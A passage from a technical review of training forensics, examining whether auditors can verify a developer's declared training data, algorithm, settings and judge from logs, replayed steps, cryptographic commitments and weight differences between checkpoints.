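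These results substantially weaken the claim that a company can forge a training log at will. But they help only a verifier who has the log, such as the checkpoints and minibatches that developers keep under proof-of-learning schemes. An auditor with only the final weights has no recorded steps to repeat. In the one-weight case, a final value of 1.3 could have come from either minibatch, or from any number of other starting points.

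Rerunning all of training doesn't solve the problem either. Baluta found that differences of $10^{-14}$, caused only by adding numbers in a different order, grew into visible differences between models over five passes through the data. A model trained from scratch on the forged data would probably differ from the owner's, but a model trained from scratch on the true data might differ too.

Claims about who judged a model's outputs during training are easier to forge than claims about its training data. A judge affects the weights only through its scores, so changing the judge's name in the log doesn't change any gradient. The forged log reproduces the weights exactly at any numerical precision, and the unforgeability test doesn't apply.

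For training data, by contrast, some accounts are more likely than others even though they can be forged. Forging one requires a developer to search for substitute minibatches, and a developer with nothing to hide has little reason to do that. Under the forging argument, then, an auditor can't prove which data was used but can still gather probabilistic evidence about it.

### One optimum, several recipes

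The algorithm itself may also be impossible to identify from what it converges to. Written out for a single prompt $x$, the RLHF objective is to maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

To find the maximum, define a new distribution by multiplying the reference probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and dividing by whatever number makes them sum to 1:

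$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(y\mid x)\right]$$

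The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the optimum is $\pi^*$.

DPO has the same optimum if the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability of preferring answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$. Rafailov and colleagues substitute the expression for the reward into this formula. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels, leaving the quantity inside the DPO loss.

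Suppose that before training a model gives two possible answers, A and B, with equal probability, and that afterward it gives A 88% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the implied difference in reward is

$$0.1\times\left[\ln\frac{0.88}{0.5}-\ln\frac{0.12}{0.5}\right]=0.1\times\ln\frac{0.88}{0.12}\approx0.20$$

It would be natural to report that the training rewarded A by 0.20 more than B. But there may have been no reward. If the developer used SFT on 100 example answers, 88 of them A and 12 of them B, the training maximizes $88\ln p+12\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of A, and the maximum is at $p=0.88$. Several other recipes have the same optimum:

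| Method | $\beta$ | Training signal | Share of A at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 0.1 | A scores 0.20 more than B | 88% |
| RLHF | 1 | A scores 1.99 more than B | 88% |
| DPO | 0.1 | Judge prefers A in about 55% of comparisons | 88% |
| DPO | 1 | Judge prefers A in 88% of comparisons | 88% |
| SFT | none | A is the answer in 88% of examples | 88% |

The DPO rows are the most troubling for an audit of oversight. A judge who barely prefers A and one who strongly prefers it can lead to the same model if the developer uses a different $\beta$ for each, so an auditor who doesn't know $\beta$ can't infer how strong the preference was.

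The existence of an implied reward also does not show that the developer trained on preferences. An auditor can compute this reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, for any two checkpoints that give nonzero probability to the same answers, including a pre-trained model and its SFT version. Because the calculation works with or without preference training, its success has a likelihood ratio of 1.

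### Rewards that lead to the same behavior

Even an auditor who knows that the developer used RLHF, and knows $\beta$, can't fully recover the reward. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount, whatever its size, to every answer's score for a given prompt changes neither the grader's preferences nor the optimal model. If one grader scores A and B at 0.20 and 0, and another scores them at −4.80 and −5, the optimal model is the same, so the auditor can't tell from it whether the grader thought both answers were acceptable or both were terrible.

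The ambiguity grows when an answer involves several steps. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) analyze what an observer can learn about a reward from unlimited data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They group the reward functions that would produce the same observations, and the size of each group measures how much the observer can't know. In their setting, an agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ by taking an action. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

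One change that preserves the optimal behavior is *potential shaping*, which replaces a reward $R$ with

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state, with zero for finished answers, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. To see the effect, ignore the discount and consider a grader who reads only the end of a two-step solution, giving 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Another grader gives 0.6 for a promising first step, then 0.4 if the solution ends correctly and −0.6 if it doesn't. Both give a total of 1 for a promising start with a correct ending and 0 for a promising start with a wrong one. By potential shaping, they have the same optimal behavior, although one is an outcome grader and the other marks each step. A step grader who rewarded good-looking steps without taking the points back after a wrong answer would generally change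 the optimum.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity remains under several kinds of observation. If the observer sees only which actions are optimal, an even wider class of rewards fits. The ambiguity from potential shaping remains if the observer sees the policy that results from adding a bonus for randomness to the reward. This is the closest case in their study to RLHF with a KL penalty. The ambiguity also remains, with a restriction on the starting states, if the observer sees how a noisy judge compares complete sequences of actions.

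Noise in the judgments can help show how strong a judge's preferences are. If a judge picks A over B 55% of the time and the noise follows the Bradley–Terry form, that frequency shows how much better the judge thinks A is. The choices of a perfectly consistent judge show only the order of its preferences.

Skalse and colleagues point out that this ambiguity is often harmless, because a developer who wants a good policy doesn't need to know which of several equivalent rewards produced it. But an auditor checking a developer's claim to have used a particular grader does need to know which one it was.

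### Training that stops short

The results about rewards describe where training would end with unlimited data and perfect optimization, which real training doesn't have. Skalse and colleagues include this among the limits of their analysis, noting that datasets are finite, reinforcement learning often fails to find the best policy, and human judges don't exactly follow the model the analysis assumes. If a developer stops training before it reaches the optimum, the final weights may retain some trace of the path training took.

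The example with two answers shows how the paths differ. The model's log-odds for A start at 0, and each method takes one gradient step with a learning rate of 1. SFT on the 88/12 examples raises the log-odds by 0.38, RLHF with $\beta=0.1$ and a reward difference of 0.20 raises them by 0.05, and DPO on the corresponding comparisons raises them by 0.005. The probability of A is then about 59%, 51% and 50%, respectively, even though all three methods would eventually reach 88%.

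Sometimes the training loss has no minimum. If a developer collects one comparison for a prompt and the judge picks A, the DPO loss keeps falling as the probability of A approaches 100%. If the finished model gives A 88% of the time, that figure would depend on when the developer stopped training and on the other examples, so using the formula for the optimum to infer the judge's preference would give the wrong answer.

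Stopping training early isn't enough to make the method identifiable. In the example, a developer using DPO could match the first SFT step by raising the learning rate 76-fold, so a single probability can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of its settings. A real network has billions of weights that affect its answers to many prompts, so two methods that agree on one answer may still differ elsewhere in the network by more than a change in learning rate or random seed would explain.

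## The view that forensics works best as a check on a declared recipe

An auditor who can't work out a training method from scratch may still be able to test a specific one. If a developer states its starting model, its training examples and their order, and its settings, those details imply particular weights at every step. The auditor can then check whether the developer's records agree with the stated details. People who hold this middle position accept that many recipes could produce the same model. They ask only whether the *declared recipe*, the developer's own account of its data, algorithm, settings and oversight, could have produced it.

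The declaration has to be specific. Anthropic says it uses its constitution at various stages of training, but almost any set of weights is compatible with that statement, so an auditor could hardly disprove it from the weights.

### Replaying segments of training

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to settle disputes over stolen models and to check training that a developer outsources. During training, the developer saves the weights every $k$ steps and logs which examples were in each minibatch, cryptographic signatures of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.

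The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the developer claims that they were random, the verifier can test this claim statistically. If the developer started from an existing model, as in post-training, that model needs a proof of its own, and so on back to a random start. The verifier then replays logged segments of $k$ steps and accepts each result that falls within a set tolerance of the next logged checkpoint.

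Replaying the whole run would take as much compute as training, so the verifier replays only the segments in which the weights changed most. Updates in a real training run tend to be small, while a fabricated log is likely to contain a large jump somewhere.

The tolerance is necessary because processors add the same numbers in different orders and so round differently. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gets 1.00, because it rounds 1.004 down twice. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.01. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that processors also differ in whether they round once or twice when they compute $a\times b+c$, and in whether they replace extremely small numbers with zero.

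Small numerical differences accumulate when a training run is repeated. Jia and colleagues trained a small image classifier for 78,000 steps, then repeated the run with the same starting weights and minibatches. The two sets of final weights were almost as far apart as those of two independently trained models, with a ratio of 0.955 between the distances. Deterministic software settings reduced the ratio to 0.569. When they instead restarted from the logged checkpoint at every step, it was about 0.001. Replay therefore works as a check on short segments, with a tolerance set above the error of an honest replay and below the distance between unrelated models. Later researchers found that a dishonest developer could fool the scheme as Jia and colleagues first proposed it.

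### Committing to the data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a harder goal, which they call Proof-of-Training-Data. Proof-of-learning only has to stop a cheat who spends less computation than honest training would take. Choi and colleagues wanted to stop anyone with a feasible amount of computation from passing off one dataset as another. Their developer gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints, and must also derive the random seed from the data:

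$$s=H\big(H(d_1)\circ H(d_2)\circ\cdots\circ H(d_a)\circ s_{\mathrm{rand}}\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, which turns any text into a short, unpredictable code, and $\circ$ joins the codes end to end. The developer picks the number $s_{\mathrm{rand}}$, so it can train on the same data more than once. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. Changing one character of one example scrambles the entire order, which makes it very hard to train a model first and then find a different dataset that fits its checkpoints.

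To check that the developer really used this order, the verifier looks for short-lived overfitting. The memorization of example $d$ at checkpoint $W$ is

$$\mathcal{M}(d,W)=\mathbb{E}_{d'\in D_v}\left[\mathcal{L}(d',W)\right]-\mathcal{L}(d,W)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $D_v$ is a set of texts held out from training. If the average loss on the held-out texts is 3.0 and the loss on $d$ is 2.8, the memorization is 0.2. On average it peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on $d$, then fades. The verifier samples examples from each segment and checks whether the peaks occur where the declared order puts them. Ordinary training examples are enough for this, so the developer doesn't need to plant canaries, random examples meant for later tests.

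Choi and colleagues tried the test on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and on Pythia, a family of open models with a published data order. With 1% of the examples, the test detected checkpoints made by averaging weights instead of training. It also distinguished honest segments from ones that skipped as little as 5% of the declared data. The researchers estimate that their new tests would take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any segments the verifier replays.

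Replaying a segment of training can detect undeclared data, which the memorization test can't do because the verifier doesn't know which examples to try. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to one segment, the replayed weights differed noticeably from the logged ones. But the verifier has to choose the right segment to replay, and the researchers concede that modest additions to a few segments would go undetected.

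This problem should be smaller for some kinds of post-training. SFT can take so little compute, as it did for InstructGPT, that an auditor with a complete log could replay all of it.

### Sealed logs and exact replay

Recent schemes try to shrink or remove the tolerance. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) audits low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. The developer seals its log with cryptographic hashes before learning which steps the auditor will replay. On matching hardware and software, all 2,100 replayed steps, on models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters, reproduced the logged results exactly. The deterministic calculations and record-keeping made training of the 7-billion-parameter models 13% to 50% slower.

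They also planted three deviations in a 100-step run: a false loss, a false report of how far the weights had moved, and a skipped update. An audit of ten randomly drawn steps accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the logged movement was zero but the replayed movement was about 0.085. Separate, targeted checks caught the other two deviations.

Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn removed the need for matching hardware by fixing the order of every sum. Anyone can replay a pre-training step of their 1.6-billion-parameter model on an ordinary computer and get identical results. *OVIG* (2026) argues that exact replay is hard to use in training systems built for speed, so it instead compares gradients and allows for differences that hardware alone can cause.

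*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines compact fingerprints of the weights with replay of about 1% of updates, which slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%. They report near-certain detection of added, removed and substituted data in the amounts a meaningful poisoning attack would need, whereas the memorization test often missed added data. However, their practical implementation relies on a program that runs on the developer's own machine, and they assume the developer can't tamper with it.

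### Reinforcement learning

Choi and colleagues say that their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates its answers during training and nobody can commit to them in advance. A developer could still log every answer and score. With those and the full training state, an auditor could replay a GRPO update just as they would an SFT step. The auditor would also have to check that the model being trained generated the answers and that the declared grader scored them.

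Rounding also makes it harder to check where the answers came from. Reinforcement learning systems usually generate answers with one program and compute gradients with another. According to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents a way to make the probabilities match bit for bit.

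*TOPLOC* (2025) works without exact agreement. The computer that generates an answer also stores a compact record of the model's activations, and a verifier recomputes them from the finished text, which is much faster than generating it. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, used this method when training a 32-billion-parameter model on answers from computers that anyone could contribute. They trusted the machines that computed the updates. They checked only that the rewards contributors reported fell within preset limits, so a false reward inside those limits would pass.

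*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves a score came from a particular reward model without publishing the model's weights. For reward models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, each proof took 50 to 206 seconds to generate and 2 to 5 seconds to check. Even at 50 seconds each, a single prover would need more than 14 years to generate proofs for the roughly 9.2 million answers in DeepSeekMath's GRPO training, so an auditor would have to rely on a sample.

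Liao and colleagues don't claim to prove that the reward model is good, and a valid proof doesn't show that the developer used the score in training. To establish that, the auditor would have to replay the update that supposedly used it. Together, the proof and the replay could connect a named reward model to a change in the weights, at least for the sampled steps. An auditor can't replay a human judge's decisions, though, and would have to rely on records of them.

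### Refuting and confirming

A failed replay is usually much stronger evidence than a successful one. Under Xia and colleagues' formula, an auditor who checks 10 of 200 steps at random has a 41% chance of picking at least one of 10 bad steps. If honest logs fail the audit one time in a thousand, and the auditor initially considers an honest log and one with 10 bad steps equally likely, a failure lowers the probability that the log is honest to about 0.2%, while a pass raises it only to about 63%.

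More replays make a pass more informative, but the number needed can be large. If only five of the 200 steps are bad, the auditor must replay 74 at random to have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. Xia and colleagues tried to reduce this number by favoring steps with unusual losses or weight changes. This shortened audits by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but lengthened them by 38% when the deviations were skipped updates, which didn't look unusual.

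Even if every step passes, the auditor has shown only that the declared recipe can produce these weights. Thudi and colleagues point out that several different checkpoints may fall within a verifier's tolerance, and forged data might also pass. Xia and colleagues likewise say that a successful audit shows only that the steps checked are consistent with the sealed records.

A failed check refutes the declaration as a whole, including the stated hardware, software and random state, but doesn't show which part is wrong. Xia and colleagues warn that a checkpoint without the optimizer's running averages or the position in the data may not reproduce the original training, even if its weights look plausible. An honest developer with incomplete records could therefore fail an audit, so the auditor should rule out such causes before alleging deception.

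### Objections from both sides

Researchers who think training leaves readable traces can object that a model's weights and behavior can reveal more than whether a declared recipe is accurate. Minder and colleagues' agent identified the broad subject of most narrow fine-tuning without any declaration to check. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) tries to infer from a model's behavior which prompts were used in its reinforcement learning. An auditor who tested only the declared recipe could miss anything the developer omitted from it.

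This criticism is fair, but such traces can also help test a declaration. If a developer declares only general chat training, but the activation differences point to invented rules for baking cakes, the auditor has evidence against the declaration even without a log.

Skeptics worry that a developer could write a false recipe that fits the artifacts. The strength of this objection depends on when the developer commits to the recipe. If it publishes the recipe after training and provides no training log, it can leave out any stage it expects auditors to miss. If it derives the random seed from the data, or seals a detailed log before the auditor chooses what to replay, it has much less freedom to misstate the data.

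Commitment alone does little to verify the judge, because a log that names the wrong judge still replays perfectly. The auditor needs evidence of where the scores came from to refute a false claim about the judge, possibly a proof like Liao and colleagues' or a rerun of the declared judge on the logged answers.

These checks also require far more cooperation than releasing a model does, since Choi and colleagues' verifier sees the data, weights and code. To keep these secret, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests rerunning parts of training in a data center that both sides trust. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a verifier confirm a calculation without seeing its private inputs.

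An auditor should ask what such a proof certifies. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that the developer carried out each update on the committed data from proofs of some property of the training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for instance, certifies that a released checkpoint reaches a claimed value on given texts, but models with quite different training histories might reach the same value.

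If the developer kept no log, the auditor cannot replay the training. The auditor can still check whether the weights and outputs are consistent with the declared recipe, but that requires knowing what each training method usually does to them.

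## Do weight differences reveal the algorithm or only its settings?

An auditor who has the checkpoints from before and after a training stage can subtract one from the other to get every change the stage made to the weights, without running the model or seeing a log. If each algorithm left a recognizable pattern in this weight difference, the auditor could use it to check a developer's claim about which algorithm it used. Researchers have tested several candidate patterns since 2025. The best known is that some kinds of training leave most of the weights exactly as they were.

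### Counting unchanged weights

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, measured this on public checkpoints with a quantity they call *update sparsity*:

$$\mathrm{sparsity}(\theta^0,\theta^1)=1-\frac{\|\theta^1-\theta^0\|_0}{n}$$

Here $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ are the weights before and after training, $n$ is the number of weights, and $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries. Two values count as equal if they differ by no more than $10^{-5}$. Reinforcement learning or preference optimization left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Even in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO for more than 8,000 steps directly on a pre-trained model, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged. Nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of changed weights, so the changes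 were not concentrated in a few layers. The normalization layers were an exception and hardly changed.

Mukherjee and colleagues found exceptions to this gap when they looked for its cause, so it is a weaker signature than its size suggests. GRPO left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with a KL penalty and 68.8% without one, so the penalty explains little. The training text mattered much more. In *rejection sampling*, the model writes many answers, a checker selects the correct ones, and the developer trains the model on those with the ordinary SFT loss. This left 91.2% of the weights unchanged in one model and 69.4% in another. DPO, in turn, changed most of the weights when the answers were unfamiliar, leaving only 6.8% and 7.7% unchanged in two models. It left 81.4% unchanged in a Llama 3.1 8B model whose DPO data was close to what it already wrote.

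Sparsity therefore seems to depend more on the data than on the loss function. Finding 90% of the weights unchanged is some evidence that the model trained on text much like its own. On-policy reinforcement learning always involves such text, but SFT alone, on filtered samples from the model, could produce the same figure. Mukherjee and colleagues also took many of their models from public releases, so other settings, including the learning rate, may have differed along with the data.

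Later measurements show that the ranges for SFT and reinforcement learning overlap. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to merge separately trained models, lists six SFT models and seven reinforcement learning models. One of the SFT models left 60.4% of its weights unchanged, while one of the reinforcement learning models left only 46.5% unchanged. Six of the seven reinforcement learning models and one of the six SFT models are above 50%. A result above 50% therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 5, which would raise an auditor's confidence in reinforcement learning from 50% to about 84%. That is useful evidence, though 13 hand-picked models give only a rough estimate.

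### What counts as a change

The result also depends on how the auditor decides that a weight is unchanged. Developers commonly store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. The gap between neighboring values therefore grows with the size of the number, from about 0.008 between 1 and 2 to 0.0625 between 8 and 16. A fixed tolerance doesn't scale in this way, so it can miss changes in small weights. If a weight doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002, a tolerance of $10^{-5}$ classes it as unchanged, although bfloat16 can easily represent the difference.

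Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one that is equivalent to checking whether the stored values are bit-for-bit identical. On their set of public models, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. These ranges still don't overlap, but the figure for an individual model can change a lot with the counting rule. For DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a math model trained with GRPO, Zhu and colleagues report 53.8%, while Wu and colleagues, using the fixed tolerance and the same starting point, report 77.4%. For DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview, the figures are 45.5% and 70.3%. An auditor can compare a new measurement with a published range only if both use the same rule.

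### How rounding hides small updates

A weight can stay the same during training even when its gradient is nonzero. Mukherjee and colleagues tracked one run of PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps, and concluded that about 70% of the weights were never touched. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) examined the gradients while training five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 weights did not change.

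Training software usually keeps a precise 32-bit copy of the weights, called the *master weights*, and rounds it to bfloat16 to run the model. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales each weight's gradient so that a typical step is about as large as the learning rate, however small the gradient was. A step changes the rounded copy only if it moves the master weight far enough to round to a different value. As a rule of thumb, a weight $w$ has to move by about $|w|/256$.

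For a weight of 0.02, that distance is

$$\frac{0.02}{256}\approx 7.8\times10^{-5}$$

At a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, which is typical of reinforcement learning, the weight needs about 26 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes. At $3\times10^{-5}$ it needs fewer than three. The master weight accumulates these small steps, but if they keep reversing direction, it may never move far enough to change the stored value. These counts are approximate, because a weight close to a rounding boundary can cross it in a single step.

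On this account, two runs that differ only in learning rate can have very different sparsity. Zhu and colleagues had already raised the learning rate in reinforcement learning and found that most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. Miahi and Belilovsky also cite earlier work in which the sparsity disappeared when models were trained entirely in 32-bit numbers. The measured sparsity therefore also depends on the file format, and an auditor who received the 32-bit master weights would probably find that nearly all of them had changed.

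Sparsity may still help identify the algorithm indirectly, because developers tend to choose different learning rates for different algorithms. Miahi and Belilovsky found that GRPO became unstable above about $5\times10^{-6}$, and they note that SFT typically uses higher rates. But this signature depends on convention, so it is easy to imitate. A developer who ran SFT at an unusually low learning rate would leave more of the weights unchanged, and an auditor might mistake the result for reinforcement learning.

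The share of weights that change also depends on the length of training. The 99% figure is for weights unchanged from one step to the next, while the ranges from public models compare the start of a stage with its end. If each step changed a random 1% of the weights, about 92% would be unchanged after eight steps. Miahi and Belilovsky found more than 98%, so later changes must often fall on the same weights or reverse earlier ones. The share of changed weights still grows over hundreds of steps. Sparsity in the PRIME run fell gradually to about 80%, and Wu and colleagues also saw it fall during PPO training.

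Even if rounding explains the sparsity, the data may still affect it. When a model trains on text it already finds likely, successive batches may push a weight in opposite directions more often, so fewer weights move far enough to round differently. None of these studies has confirmed this by varying the data while holding the learning rate and number of steps fixed. Until one does, an auditor should treat sparsity as the combined result of the data, the learning rate, the length of training and the number format.

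### Where the updates land

Zhu and colleagues accept that sparsity is a surface effect, but argue that reinforcement learning and SFT change different parts of the network. Their argument uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece takes how far the input points in direction $v_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$, and adds the result to the output in direction $u_i$. The *principal directions* are those with the largest $\sigma_i$, so they account for the matrix's largest effects. If a matrix has $\sigma_1=3$ and $\sigma_2=1$, an input along $v_1$ comes out three times as long, while an input along $v_2$ keeps its length.

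In the models Zhu and colleagues examined, SFT substantially rotated the principal directions and changed the $\sigma_i$, while reinforcement learning barely changed either. The researchers also rebuilt each matrix from its principal directions alone and identified the largest individual weights in the result. Reinforcement learning changed fewer of these *principal weights* than expected by chance. The researchers call this learning off the principals. They attribute it to how little each on-policy step changes the output probabilities, combined with the structure the network acquired in pre-training.

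An experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that the pattern is not just a measurement artifact. They ran reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, letting only some of the weights change. Training went worst when only the most principal half could change. When they froze the weights that were both principal and large and trained the remaining 70% or so, the run closely followed ordinary training and reached similar accuracy.

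However, the off-principal pattern can't identify a particular reinforcement learning algorithm. At best, it distinguishes SFT from other post-training methods. Zhu and colleagues found it in models trained with GRPO, several related algorithms, DPO, and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

It may also depend on settings. The limited rotation follows partly from the size of the update. Zhu and colleagues bound the angle $\Theta$ between the top $k$ directions before and after training by

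$$\sin\Theta\le\frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}}$$

where $\|\Delta W\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the update can stretch an input. With $\sigma_1=3$, $\sigma_2=1$ and an update of size 0.1, the top direction can turn by only about 3°. An update five times as large could turn it by about 15°. Nothing in this formula refers to the algorithm, so SFT with a small enough update would also leave the principal directions almost unchanged. In one comparison Zhu and colleagues matched the SFT and reinforcement learning models on math performance, but models with the same score can have updates of very different sizes.

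Rounding complicates the result on principal weights because these weights tend to be large, and large weights have to move further before their stored values change. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed small weights more often than chance would predict, and that many of the principal weights it did change were small. To show that the network's structure causes the pattern, they rotated or rearranged the weights in certain layers without altering what the network computes. In those layers, the locations of the changes then matched those from an ordinary run no better than chance, while in other layers they still matched. But rotating a matrix also changes which weights are small, so rounding might produce at least part of this result.

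The most discouraging finding for an auditor may be that the locations of the changed weights depend little on the training recipe. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one attention matrix, on average 58% of the weights that changed in at least one of a pair of runs changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. An auditor can therefore learn more from these locations about the starting model than about how the developer trained it.

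Research on activations points to a similar contrast between SFT and the other methods. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied repetition and sycophancy in 23 models from four families. In controlled training runs, SFT changed the internal patterns behind these behaviors, while reward optimization largely preserved them.

### Comparing the directions of updates

Counting changed weights ignores whether each weight went up or down, and by how much. Two updates can change the same weights in unrelated ways. If one adds 1 to both of two weights, and another adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second, the locations match perfectly but the directions have nothing in common. A measure that captures this is the cosine similarity of the two weight differences:

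$$\cos(\Delta W,\Delta W')=\frac{\langle\Delta W,\Delta W'\rangle}{\|\Delta W\|\,\|\Delta W'\|}$$

It is 1 if the updates point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, or orthogonal.

*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to compare training methods on one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The offline methods, which train on a fixed dataset, all used the same math answers, written by a stronger model. In ordinary, online GRPO, the model trained on answers it wrote itself. All the runs compared used LoRA on the attention layers and the same random seed.

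| Method | How it uses the answers | Cosine with SFT |
|---|---|---|
| RFT | SFT on the correct answers only | 0.977 |
| RIFT | SFT with each answer weighted by its reward | 0.967 |
| Offline GRPO | Group advantages on the fixed answers | about 0.74 |
| DFT | SFT with each token's loss multiplied by its probability | 0.572 |
| DPO | Pairs of correct and incorrect answers | about 0.06 |
| Online GRPO | Group advantages on the model's own new answers | 0.025 |

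The result for RFT (rejection-sampling fine-tuning) is a warning for anyone auditing oversight, because it shows that a judge can work exactly as the developer claims and hardly change the direction of training. A program checked every answer and RFT used only those that passed, yet the update pointed in almost the same direction as when SFT used all of them, right or wrong. A stricter judge might have had more effect, since the two datasets would have been much alike if the stronger model was usually correct.

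The two versions of GRPO suggest that the source of the answers matters more than the formula. Nikolich and colleagues split each update into a part along the SFT direction and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was 67% as long as the whole update for offline GRPO and 99.8% as long for online GRPO. They conclude that the offline methods resemble each other partly because they train on the same fixed answers.

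Near-orthogonality alone is weak evidence about the algorithm, though, because two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions almost always have a cosine near zero. Online GRPO also had a cosine of only −0.16 with DAPO, a close variant of GRPO, so the two shared no on-policy direction that an auditor could look for. Wu and colleagues also compared two pairs of released reinforcement learning models, each pair trained from a common starting point, and found that the updates within each pair were nearly orthogonal in almost every layer.

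The random seed can have a larger effect than the choice of method. When Nikolich and colleagues repeated SFT with a second seed, the cosine between the two runs was between 0.07 and 0.36, depending on the learning rate. In the same series of tests, SFT and RFT runs that shared a seed had a cosine of 0.996. An auditor who ran SFT as a reference with the wrong seed could therefore get a cosine of 0.07 with a model that the developer had trained by SFT, about the same as the figure for DPO in the table.

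LoRA causes much of this variation. It represents the update to a matrix as a product of two smaller ones:

$$\Delta W=\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The matrix $A$ determines which input directions the update responds to, $B$ determines which output directions it changes, and $\alpha/r$ is a constant scale. Training starts from a random $A$ set by the seed, and a short run at a low learning rate changes it little. Across the two seeds, the main input directions of the SFT updates had a similarity of only 0.07, but the main output directions had a similarity of 0.99. Training every weight directly avoids this source of randomness, so the seed results may not carry over to models trained without LoRA.

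The output directions are a more promising signature. With the same seed, their average similarity was 0.97 to 0.98 among SFT, RFT and RIFT, but only 0.11 between those methods and DPO. Since SFT's output direction hardly changed with the seed, an auditor might be able to use it without knowing the developer's seed.

The learning rate remains a problem because changing it tenfold, with the same method and seed, reduced the cosine to about 0.55. Nikolich and colleagues trained DPO at a tenth of SFT's learning rate and on about 1,800 pairs, while SFT had about 75,000 answers. They say they can't separate the effect of DPO's loss from that of its settings.

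They also measured the loss along a straight line between two sets of weights. Averaging the SFT updates from the two seeds raised the loss by only 0.004, so the two runs had in practice reached the same solution despite their low cosine similarity. Moving from RIFT toward DPO increased the loss sharply after the halfway point. This test could help an auditor recognize equivalent runs, but the measure penalizes models that write long solutions before the answer, as the DPO model did.

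### How far apart reruns end up

Chen and colleagues judged whether a difference between two checkpoints was large by comparing it with the *rerun spread*, the distance between models trained with the same recipe but different seeds. They measured activations rather than weight differences, but their statistical test works with any measure of distance.

They used sparse autoencoders to find pairs of concepts, one in an earlier layer and one in a later layer, that were active together on 500 passages of ordinary text. For each model, they kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. The distance between two models is the fraction of distinct pairs across their two lists that appear on only one list. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, several times with each recipe and compared the runs with the base model and with one another.

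| Recipe | Distance between reruns | Distance from base | Runs outside the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.062 | 5 of 5 |
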